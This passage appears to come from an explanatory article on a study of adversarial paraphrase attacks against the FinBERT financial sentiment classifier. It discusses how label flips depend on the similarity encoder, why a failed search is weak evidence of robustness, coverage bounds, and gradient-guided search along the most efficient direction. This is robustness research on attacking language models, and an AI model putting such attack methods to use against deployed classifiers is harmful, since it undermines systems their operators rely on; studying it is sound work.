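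These results depend on the encoder, because the experiment counts any change of label as a flip and relies on the similarity score to show that the paraphrase has kept its meaning. If a paraphrase turned a rise in profit into a fall, FinBERT would be right to change its label. MiniLM may well miss such a reversal, since a larger version of it was one of the strong encoders that behaved like USE in Chiang and Lee's antonym test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe successful attacks as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability, but that holds only if the paraphrase has kept its meaning.

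### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A search that finds no valid paraphrase that changes the label shows only that none of the candidates it tried would work. In the FinBERT experiment, trying four paraphrases per sentence flipped the label of at most 11% of the sentences, trying 25 flipped 31%, and trying all of them flipped 39%. Stopping at four would have made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

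The theory predicted 97%, but that isn't the true rate either, because the linear approximation exaggerates. The paper's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. It says the rank correlation covers sentences that flipped, and gives their number as 184 of 185, far more than 39%. The search counted only movement towards the closest rival label, which may explain part of the difference.

A failed search would be strong evidence if the candidates covered the whole permitted region densely. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that if every point within 0.75η of the original has a candidate within 0.25η of it, a failed search rules out any flip within half the budget, as long as the linear approximation holds. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions, and 32 directions would need at least 3³², or about 1.9 quadrillion. In the experiment, the paraphrases for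 the median sentence left a gap of at least 83% of the budget along the line that moves FinBERT most efficiently towards the boundary.

Testing more sentences doesn't solve this. If a search fails on all 100 independently chosen sentences, one can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at most about 3% of similar sentences. But this limit applies only to that search, and a better one might succeed on many of the same sentences.

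A search that uses the gradients of both models can do much better by testing points only along the most efficient line. A few closely spaced points there come close to the worst case for that classifier. But these points are usually mixtures of words that nobody could type, so the attacker still has to find a real sentence nearby.
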